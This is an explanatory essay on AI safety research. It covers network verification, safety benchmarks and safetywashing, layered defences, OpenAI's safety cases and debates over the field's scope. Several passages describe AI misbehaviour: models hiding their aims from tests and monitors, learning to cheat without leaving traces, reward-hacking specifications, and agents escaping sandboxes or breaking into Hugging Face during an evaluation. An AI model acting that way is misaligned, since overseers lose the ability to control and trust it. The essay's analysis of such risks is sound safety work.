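Researchers have compared these tools in a yearly competition since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven tools and on networks ranging from about 100 parameters (weights) to 138 million. The table shows some of the tasks. The organisers deliberately include hard cases, so a network's appearance in the table doesn't mean that any tool proved the property.

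| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Every point in a box around known paraphrases gets the same label |
| Power-grid predictor | 4,000 to 680,000 | Its settings stay close to the grid's limits when demand varies a little |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same when every colour value changes by at most 1/255 |
| Indoor object recogniser | 466,000 to 7.4 million | The label stays the same when the camera moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre |
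| Large image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when some or all of the pixels change |

The winning tool settled 2,575 cases in the main part of the competition, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in the other 1,082. That is an advance on 2015, when Russell and colleagues could cite only a few attempts to verify neural networks.

These networks are still far smaller than leading models. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, over 1,200 times as many as the largest network in the competition. It is also a transformer, a design that is particularly hard to verify. It is more than two million times the size of the vision transformers in the table, which their designers deliberately made shallow and narrow.

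Verification tools make mistakes too. Three of the seven tools gave a total of 62 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, though 55 came from a tool that works by sampling and whose positive answers aren't meant as proofs. Kaulen and colleagues also found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another, because the machines rounded numbers differently. For now, users have to trust each tool's own code, but Kaulen and colleagues hope eventually to require every tool to produce a proof that another program can check.

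The certified properties are also narrow. Hendrycks and colleagues warned researchers not to focus too much on attacks that make small changes to an input. A certificate against such attacks doesn't cover someone who rotates a film's picture to get it past a copyright detector, or malware that evades a detector without resembling any harmless program.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposed a way to get guarantees for much more capable systems. Russell and Tegmark were co-authors, so two of the three people behind the 2015 priorities were still working towards proof nine years later.

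The proposal has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. In the notation of the 2015 priorities, the world model supplies φ and the specification is ψ. The guarantee can also be a limit on the probability of harm.

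Verifying an AI's output rather than its network avoids the problem of size. Suppose an AI plans which power stations to run tomorrow and has to supply a proof that its plan won't overload any line. The verifier checks the plan, so the size of the network that wrote it doesn't matter. If the AI can't supply a proof, the grid's operators use their ordinary plan.

Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that such a proof is about symbols and is only as good as the model that connects them to the world. Engineers have good equations for power lines, but nobody has equations that predict what an unfamiliar molecule will do in a human body, or how a million readers will react to a persuasive article. Even the competition's power-grid task is approximate. Its designers admit that their variations in demand don't exactly match physical laws.

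Supporters can answer that a world model may include uncertainty about its own accuracy. If tomorrow's demand could be 5% higher than the forecast, the AI can prove its plan safe for anything up to 10% higher. This works when people know roughly how wrong the model could be. For an AI that gives medical advice, a model with margins wide enough to be trustworthy might rule out every useful answer. So the proposal looks strongest for machines that do a limited job in well-understood surroundings, and weakest for general assistants like those the leading companies sell.

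### Cheaper proofs and the missing specification

Proof has also taken too much work for most software. Gerwin Klein and colleagues, who verified the seL4 operating-system core, reported in 2009 that the proof had taken about 20 person-years for some 8,700 lines of code. AI could reduce this work considerably, because AI systems can write proofs in languages such as Lean, where a small program checks every step. Nobody has to trust the AI or even follow its reasoning. If the AI makes a mistake, the checker rejects the proof and the AI tries again.

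A proof checker can confirm that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification is right. Suppose a programmer wants a program that sorts a list, but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the proof is very short. The programmer also needed to specify that the output must contain the same items as the input.

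AI could worsen or reduce this weakness. Training an AI to produce valid proofs gives it an incentive to favor specifications that are easy to satisfy, which would be another kind of reward hacking. But an AI could also show the programmer the strangest program that meets a draft specification. If that program just returned the empty list, the programmer would see the mistake immediately. Someone would still have to judge whether the program was strange.

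Making proofs easier to produce would probably help most with the software around a model. Engineers can state precisely that no program in a sandbox can write to memory outside it, and that specification stays the same however clever the model becomes.

### Results that hold in new settings

Experiments can cover systems and goals that nobody knows how to formalise. Without first defining harm, Amodei and colleagues could test whether an agent breaks vases. If the agent breaks even one in a new room, the method doesn't carry over, but a series of successes proves little.

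Suppose a system completes 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of this would be only 5% (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a tester can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in a million would take about 3 million trials without a failure.

That applies only to the setting in which the trials took place. For a claim about new settings, the number of settings tested matters more than the number of trials. A method that fails in 26% of settings would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all of the first ten (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). So success in ten different toy environments can't rule out failure in a quarter of similar new ones, and it is even weaker evidence about a different kind of setting, such as an office full of people.

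For this reason, the 2016 standard works better for rejecting a method than for approving one. Training from human preferences did carry over from simulated robots to chatbots, but researchers learned this only by trying it on each new kind of system.

### Benchmarks and general capability

With a benchmark, researchers in different laboratories can compare methods on the same test, and critics can spend years looking for flaws in it. Hendrycks and colleagues thought this time was important because experts can miss flaws even in mathematics. Alfred Kempe's published proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map, passed peer review and went unchallenged for years before someone found the error. They also wanted benchmarks to include extreme conditions that cause large drops in accuracy, and not just mild ones, so that researchers could find a system's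 breaking point.

A system's score on a safety benchmark can rise for reasons unrelated to safety research. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues tested how often this happens. The title refers to presenting ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety.

The researchers first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. They put the tests on a common scale and found the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models, and the researchers used each model's value on it as its capability score.

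They then compared these scores with the results on each safety benchmark using Spearman's correlation, which depends only on the order of the models. With n models and no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two rankings. Suppose five models have the same order on both lists except that the top two change places. Then Σd² = 1 + 1 = 2, and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, or 90%. If the second list reversed the first, ρ would be −100%.

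| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench and capability | 78.7% |
| MT-Bench and computing power used in training | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena and capability | 62.1% |
| Chatbot Arena and computing power used in training | 61.5% |
| One capability test and another, on average | 67.5% |

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure how much people like a model's answers, or another model's prediction of this. Researchers had used them to measure alignment. But MT-Bench correlates more strongly with general capability than capability tests, on average, correlate with each other. A company could therefore improve its "alignment" score by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues treat a correlation below 40% as low, and recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark report its correlation with general capability.

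If a more capable model makes fewer mistakes about medicine, its users are safer, whatever caused the change. The high correlation between safety scores and capability matters more to a funder, because those mistakes would probably become rarer without any safety research. It also matters to a developer who wants to know whether a safety method works. Suppose capability alone would predict a score of 60 for the new model, and it gets 62. The method can account for at most 2 points of the improvement, even if the previous model scored 45.

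Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good either. A benchmark that scored models by tossing coins would have a correlation of about zero. The models in the study, which include Llama-3 70B, are much weaker than the leading ones now, so the exact figures may have changed.

A later criticism is that single-prompt tests and refusal rates for harmful requests may not reveal how a model behaves in real use. Anthropic made this criticism in a paper published in November 2026, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A user can keep rephrasing a request or change the context gradually. If a model scores 99% on a refusal benchmark and refuses each attempt independently at that rate, somebody who tries 50 times has about a 39% chance of getting an answer (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

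### Four layers and one shared cause

Hendrycks and colleagues didn't expect any one method to be enough. They used the Swiss cheese model, which the psychologist James Reason developed to explain accidents. Each protection is a slice of cheese with holes, and harm gets through only where the holes in all the slices line up.

Suppose a company has four layers of protection, and each misses 10% of failures. If the layers fail independently, 0.1⁴ = 0.0001 of failures, or 1 in 10,000, get past all four. This makes layering attractive when safety can't be proved, because no single layer has to catch more than 90% of failures.

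Now suppose that in 1% of cases a shared cause defeats all four layers together. The rate becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0101

or about 1 in 100. Nearly all the failures that get through are now due to the shared cause. A fifth layer with the same weakness would leave the rate at about 1 in 100. One without it would reduce the rate to about 1 in 1,000, even if it also missed 10% of failures. The company should therefore spend its money on a different kind of protection before it improves the ones it has.

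A model that hides its aims could defeat two layers of protection at once by behaving well in alignment tests and writing harmless-looking reasoning for the monitor to read. Someone with an administrator's stolen password could also defeat two layers, if it lets them open the sandbox and switch off the alarms.

Repeated attempts also make the figures worse. If an attempt to escape succeeds 1 time in 10,000 and 1,200 agents each make one independent attempt, there is an 11% chance that at least one succeeds. About 1,200 agents were exchanging messages before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

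Human operators are another weak point. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted detectors that raise few false alarms, because operators who hear too many stop paying attention. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a day with a million actions, 10 of them harmful, it raises about 10,000 false alarms and 9 real ones. The operator is likely to miss some of the 9, so this layer probably misses more than 10% of harmful actions.

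### Safety cases at OpenAI

Developers who rely on several layers of protection need a way to argue that the layers together are enough. Other industries use a *safety case*, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. This is a weaker standard than the 2015 guarantee, and someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

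A safety case can use all the kinds of evidence discussed so far. Suppose a developer claims that a model won't reach outside computers during training. The argument might combine a proof about the core of the sandbox, attacks by the developer's own staff on the network around it, and an experiment that measures how many staged escapes the monitor catches. A critic can then challenge a particular step, for example by pointing out that the proof assumes a correctly configured network.

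OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that matching the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power would be hard because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

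The guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. Under them, developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, track whether models recognise tests, and stop work if set limits are exceeded. They should also use models from the training run to attack their own sandboxes, and keep unalterable records of what agents did. A live monitor should alert a person on call and automatically pause a run before it causes harm.

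One guideline for keeping the layers independent is that the automated graders that decide a model's reward shouldn't have access to its written reasoning. If they did, a model that wrote "I'll cheat here" would lose reward, and it might learn to cheat without writing it down, which would remove the evidence that the monitor needs.

The guidelines apply only to reinforcement-learning training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) also covers use inside the company and release to the public. It describes four layers of protection: the model's alignment, sandboxes, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. During training, OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment, so it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring and gives the model no live internet access. Alignment becomes more important after release, when the model has more freedom. OpenAI wrote that the Hugging Face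 incident had shown why it shouldn't rely on sandboxes alone.

Outsiders have already found weaknesses in these protections. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October with additional safeguards. Later that month, METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. It is better for evaluators to find them than for a model to, but a safety case written on 1 October would presumably have assumed they didn't exist.

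The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out. They include written dissents before a run and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. He also wanted the board and technical staff to have a veto, and wanted OpenAI to count an attempted escape as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. Counting such attempts makes sense on the Swiss cheese model, because an attempt that only the last layer stops has revealed holes in all the others. He didn't think the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

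### Testing the standards themselves

Researchers could use incident reports to check whether proof could be enough. They could ask engineers to write a system's specifications before it goes into use, and later count how many harmful incidents violated one. If 98 out of 100 did, proving that the system met its specifications would have prevented almost all the harm, provided the world model was right, but if only 40 did, the other 60 would have happened even with that proof.

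The evidence for benchmarks would be that scores recorded before release predict how often models cause harm in use. The predictions would have to hold for several generations of models and be more accurate than predictions based on capability alone. Outsiders could check this only if companies published their incident rates.

The case for layers depends on how often they fail together, which developers can measure by staging failures. With four layers that each miss 10%, about 10 of 100,000 staged failures should get through if the layers are independent, and about 1,010 if they share the 1% weakness described above. Testing each layer separately wouldn't reveal the difference, because each would miss about 10% either way. OpenAI has tested monitors on recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts to evade or disable the monitors, according to Business Standard. But staged failures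 include only the shared causes that somebody has thought of, so a result of 10 in 100,000 would justify confidence against known attacks but much less against a model that can invent new ones.

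## Whether AI safety should cover more than accidents

A stolen password or an unanswered alarm can defeat several layers of protection at once, although neither is a fault in a model. The three agendas differ on whether AI safety should include such problems.

Russell and colleagues took the widest view. They wanted AI to benefit society, so they included anything that might prevent a working machine from doing so, including unemployment and liability law. They called the research "by necessity interdisciplinary".

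Although Amodei and colleagues thought work on neighbouring topics, such as privacy and fairness, had "both urgency and great promise", they deliberately limited their subject to accidents because machine-learning researchers could start experiments on them at once. A student can find out fairly quickly whether an agent breaks vases, but not whether a basic income would make up for lost work. The narrow focus also let readers work on accidents without taking a position on fairness or superintelligence.

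Hendrycks and colleagues partly restored the broader scope by adding misuse, cyber defence and institutional decisions. They reasoned that a model is more likely to fail, or to serve the wrong purpose, if its surroundings are insecure or turbulent. For example, if a perfectly aligned model runs a chemical plant's valves from an ordinary computer, an intruder who takes over the computer also takes over the valves. They didn't trust the market to prevent such failures, because competing companies take shortcuts, and they noted that regulators usually write strong safety rules only after a catastrophe.

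Hendrycks and colleagues still left policy, privacy, fairness and ethics to others, and strongly supported that work in almost the same words used in 2016. But they defined the subject mostly by the kind of work involved, whereas in 2016 it had been defined by the kind of harm. For example, helping a president avoid misjudging a crisis was part of the subject in 2021 if the help came from a forecasting model, but not if it came from a better-informed diplomat. They expected the subject to grow, perhaps to include tools for auditing the industry and machine learning that helps people cooperate.

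### Real failures and the 2016 categories

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) looked for real cases of three of the five problems from 2016. Their main cases all began before 2020, so none of them involves chatbots or agents built on language models.

For safe exploration, they used self-driving cars as the example. Companies gather training data on public roads, so the learning process puts people at risk. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to identify her as a pedestrian because she was crossing outside a crosswalk. In May 2016 a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, crashed into a lorry in Florida and killed the Tesla's driver. The system hadn't distinguished the white side of the lorry from the sky.

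Raji and Dobbe point out that everyone expected such software to fail sometimes, which is why each car had a person in it. Uber's operator was looking at a phone. Her managers could check afterwards how operators behaved but rarely did, and federal investigators criticised the company's "inadequate safety culture". Raji and Dobbe call this the official cause, but the investigators gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause and the company's failings as contributing factors. The Tesla driver could have taken over at any time, so the car was interruptible in the technical sense. But he relied too much on the automation, and the car monitored his attention through his handling of the steering wheel, which was a poor guide.

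The operator can matter as much as the software. Suppose a self-driving car's software fails to notice 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and an attentive operator corrects 99% of these failures. The car then hits 1 pedestrian in 100,000. If the operator is on the phone and corrects only half, the car hits 1 in 2,000, which is 50 times as many. To offset the operator's distraction, engineers would have to reduce the software's failures to 1 in 50,000.

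Raji and Dobbe chose the Netflix Prize as their example of side effects. Netflix released records of its customers' film ratings so that outsiders could compete to improve its recommendations. Other researchers showed how to identify people in the data, and customers sued. American law gives video records unusually strong protection, and Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have conceded without that protection. They contrast this with screen addiction, where companies face less legal risk and have changed less.

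They also describe harms that occur before a model is used. Companies collect millions of photographs of faces to train recognition systems, pay people badly to label disturbing images, and use a lot of energy. Adding a penalty for side effects to a robot's reward can't reduce the harms caused by building the robot.

Their case study for scalable oversight is a cancer adviser from IBM's Watson line. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy law prevented the system from using patient records, so it relied on official guidelines and journal articles. Its advice was often too general to help, and when the project ended, no doctor was confident enough to use it on real patients.

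Watson also adapted badly to new evidence. In 2018 a new drug for tumours with a particular mutation led doctors to revise their lung cancer guidelines, although the trial had included only four lung cancer patients, too few to change Watson's predictions. Raji and Dobbe present this as a reason for the project's closure, but M. D. Anderson had already broken with IBM by 2017. Raji and Dobbe suggest choosing more suitable uses, and note that IBM had more success with genetic data, which laboratories record in a consistent form.

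Raji and Dobbe conclude from these cases that researchers should study ordinary engineering mistakes, such as poor testing and maintenance, and check their categories against real incidents. They also object to defining an accident by what the designer intended. Under the 2016 definition, a harm to others that the designer knowingly accepts isn't an accident, however many people it affects. Raji and Dobbe want the people affected to help set the safety requirements and to have a real way to object.

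A defender of the 2016 list can answer much of this criticism. Amodei and colleagues classified technical causes, and a crash can have both a technical and an organisational cause. Better pedestrian detection would also have saved the woman in Tempe. Amodei and colleagues listed privacy as a separate subject, so the Netflix case is a poor test of their side-effects category. A few cases chosen to fit three problems can't show how often badly run companies are the main cause of harm. Raji and Dobbe also left out distributional shift, which seems to describe the Tesla's mistake about the white lorry quite well.

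The defence is weaker for remedies. Several of those proposed in 2016 need a person to approve an action, answer a question or take over. They don't work if that person is looking at a phone, so even a researcher who cares only about accidents needs to know how companies supervise their staff.

### Systems that serve more than one person

Andrew Critch, who had worked on agent theory at MIRI, wanted AI safety to cover more than accidents for a different reason. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) sets out 29 research directions that might reduce the chance of AI causing human extinction. Critch and Krueger are most concerned with "prepotent" AI, meaning AI that people couldn't stop and that would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has. Such a system wouldn't have to be cleverer than people in every way. A virus, for example,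 can kill a much more intelligent animal by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond.

Critch and Krueger agree with Amodei and colleagues that people can discuss accidents productively without mentioning extreme scenarios. But they say their work differs from the 2016 paper, which doesn't directly address AI systems that serve several parties or cover models of how people think. The 2016 paper is also mostly about accidents, whereas Critch and Krueger include people who release destructive AI deliberately, and social conditions that encourage recklessness, such as a race between developers.

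The cleaning robot has one owner and works alone, but Critch and Krueger doubt that powerful systems would stay in that position for long. Once one person could delegate important work to one system, other people would want a share of the control, and the system's creators might disagree about how to use it. The creators could also make money by selling copies, and rival laboratories would try to build their own, so many people would soon be delegating to many systems.

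Several AI systems could do harm together even if each served its owner perfectly. Suppose ten farms share an underground water supply, and each has an AI system to run its pumps. An extra hour of pumping earns a farm $10 but lowers the water level, which costs all ten farms $2 each. A system that serves its owner well will pump, because the owner still gains $8. When all ten systems pump, each farm earns $10 and loses $20. Every system did what its designer wanted, so research on giving each one the right objective for its owner wouldn't help.

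Critch and Krueger also describe a case where nobody is clearly responsible. One group releases a system that is harmless because it lacks some important ability. Another group publishes an algorithm that supplies this ability, and the first group's system finds and uses it. Each group might have tested its own work carefully and found nothing wrong.

Critch and Krueger acknowledge that people have often solved problems like the shared water supply by agreeing on rules. They mention the treaty banning the chemicals that destroyed the ozone layer, which governments signed in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered the danger. As a counterexample, they give the "flash crash" of May 2010, when competing firms' trading programs drove share prices down within minutes. They don't claim to know which example better predicts the future, and argue only that it is wise to work on the technical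 problems before anyone needs the answers.

Hendrycks and colleagues also discuss the flash crash, but they put it under robustness, as an example of automated systems failing to cope with an unusual event. The choice of category affects which remedy a researcher looks for first. On the robustness view, the remedy is a trading program that doesn't overreact. But if the programs' effects on each other caused the crash, the remedy may be a market-wide rule, such as a pause in trading when prices fall too fast.

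This broader scope also brought back some formal agent theory. One of Critch and Krueger's directions builds on the result that programs can cooperate by proving things about each other's code. People can't publish their source code to prove they are trustworthy, so an economy of such programs might exclude them. Critch and Krueger ask which economic and social roles people could hold without giving anyone a reason to replace them with machines.

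### Who defines the subject

Other critics have studied the people who decide what counts as AI safety. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe a community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. They trace it to the study of existential risk, to effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and to longtermism (which gives great weight to the distant future). They examined the community's web forums, careers advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. They worry that its moral convictions and factual claims have become hard to separate, while its members have moved into companies, universities and policy organisations.

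Shazeda Ahmed argued at a workshop co-hosted by Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society that these shared ideas had made the community enviably effective at building a field. The funding of the three agendas fits her account. Open Philanthropy, which has close ties to effective altruism, helped fund the grant programme that supported Christiano's work on the 2016 paper. Hendrycks worked on the 2021 paper with fellowships from Open Philanthropy and the American government.

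But the funders' interests didn't simply determine the contents. Critch and Krueger found no direct discussion of existential risk in either the 2015 or the 2016 document. Members of the community also disagree with each other. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts and found more opposition than he had expected to standard views, such as the belief that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. Even if Ahmed and colleagues are right about where the community's beliefs came from, that doesn't show whether the beliefs are true.

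For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work up to 1 November 2023 and followed citations from 11 influential papers, including the 2015 priorities and the 2016 paper. They found 2,783 papers, kept 383, and sorted those into eight types of risk. The table lists these types from most to least studied. Its last column gives the nearest match in the 2016 paper, though some matches are rough.

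| Type of risk | What the research is about | Nearest match in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | Classifiers that cope with wrong labels or corrupted images | Distributional shift |
| Lack of monitoring | Explaining what a network has learned | Transparency, as related work |
| System misspecification | Getting the requirements for a system wrong | Side effects |
| Lack of control enforcement | Agents whose goals differ from people's preferences | Reward hacking and scalable oversight |
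| Unsafe exploration | Agents that break limits while they learn | Safe exploration |
| Adversarial attacks | Inputs or training data designed to mislead a model | Security, as related work |
| Non-stationary distributions | Surroundings that change over time | Distributional shift |
| Undesirable behaviour | Agents that rewrite themselves or resist correction | Shutdown, in a parenthesis |

The smallest group contains the papers that directly discuss existential risk and much of the agent theory. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the work of older safety engineering, such as making aircraft reliable. They don't want to end research on existential risk, but they worry that equating AI safety with it excludes some researchers, misleads the public and turns people who doubt those risks against safety measures.

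Their method partly determines this result. They searched for AI papers that used words such as "safe", "robust" and "align", so they were bound to find many about robustness, though they did require each paper to give safety as a motive. They also left out most preprints and all forum posts, where much of the work on existential risk appears. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers concerned about existential risk built their own institutions outside academia, so a search of academic databases would undercount their work.

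The review is therefore good evidence that much technical safety research is unrelated to extinction. It gives less support to the broad scope of the 2015 agenda, because most of the eight types resemble something in the 2016 paper and none is about wages or liability.

Counting papers can't settle what AI safety should include. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a simple definition, that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Under this definition, work on privacy and bias counts as AI safety, as does work on reward hacking. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also want a broader field, but they recommend something close to treating it as a branch of safety engineering, an idea Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject.

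### Disagreements about facts and about who should do the work

Evidence could settle some of these disputes. Investigators can ask how many harmful failures a better model would have prevented, and how many would have taken a better-run company to prevent. Researchers can also run experiments to test whether AI systems that each serve their owner well do damage when they interact.

Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Raji and Dobbe could agree with Amodei and colleagues about every detail of the Tempe crash and still disagree about what a machine-learning researcher should do next. One could argue for improving pedestrian detection, because the researcher knows how to do that, or for studying how companies supervise test drivers, because too few people do.

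A research paper can reasonably take a narrow scope, since other papers can cover topics such as fairness. Russell and colleagues showed the drawback of a wide scope, because many of their questions about law and economics came with no method for answering them. But if a government or funder adopts a narrow scope, there may be nobody left to work on the problems it excludes.

Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, thought the usual technical agenda couldn't answer the critical questions without studying society as well. At the time, companies were investing in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products, and Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on large models. The taskforce became Britain's AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias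 or freedom of speech.

### The scope of the agendas of 2025 and 2026

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, April 2025) divides severe harms from very capable AI into four kinds. In misuse, a user tells the system to do harm. In misalignment, the system knowingly does something its developer didn't intend. In mistakes, the system does harm without realising it. Structural risks come from many people and systems interacting, with none of them clearly at fault.

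Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment. They expect ordinary engineering, such as testing, to deal with many mistakes, and think structural risks need new norms and institutions that one developer can't supply. This focus excludes some problems that were central in 2016. For example, Amodei and colleagues imagined an agent that overloads a power grid because it wrongly but confidently perceives an electricity shortage. Under Google DeepMind's definitions, this is a mistake rather than misuse or misalignment.

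*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a conference of researchers from several countries. It groups research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. Most of this research is technical. Russell and Tegmark, two of the three people who wrote the 2015 priorities, also helped write this list, which is closer in scope to the 2021 paper.

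The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises evidence for governments and has a wider scope, covering malicious use, malfunctions, and risks to society as a whole, including effects on jobs and people's autonomy. Its informal reviewers included Hendrycks, Dobbe, and the labour economist David Autor.

The scope of these documents seems to depend mainly on their readers. Google DeepMind's paper covers what a developer can do, the Singapore Consensus covers what researchers can do, and the International AI Safety Report covers what governments may have to deal with. These differences in scope are not evidence of disagreement about which harms are real.

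### The cyber warning five years later

Hendrycks and colleagues feared in 2021 that models would let people with little skill launch cyberattacks, and would make attacks faster, stealthier and more numerous, with power grids among the possible targets. They called the severity of the risk speculative, but were concerned because models were rapidly learning to write code and there was very little research on using deep learning for cybersecurity.

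Part of that warning has come true. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking skills, the sort of attack that used to need skilled people.

The break-in is weaker evidence about misuse. It doesn't show whether a beginner could direct such agents against a chosen target. It also doesn't show that attackers have gained an advantage over defenders, who can use the same skills to find and repair weaknesses first.

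The break-in also doesn't fit the division between accidents and misuse. It was an accident by the 2016 definition, because OpenAI hadn't meant its agents to attack a real company, but it was a cyberattack by the 2021 list.

The distinction still matters for choosing a defence. If a company checks its customers' identities, it may keep out a criminal, but the check won't stop an agent that attacks the wrong target while working for an honest customer. Training the agent to stay within its assignment could prevent that attack, but wouldn't help if a criminal gave the assignment.
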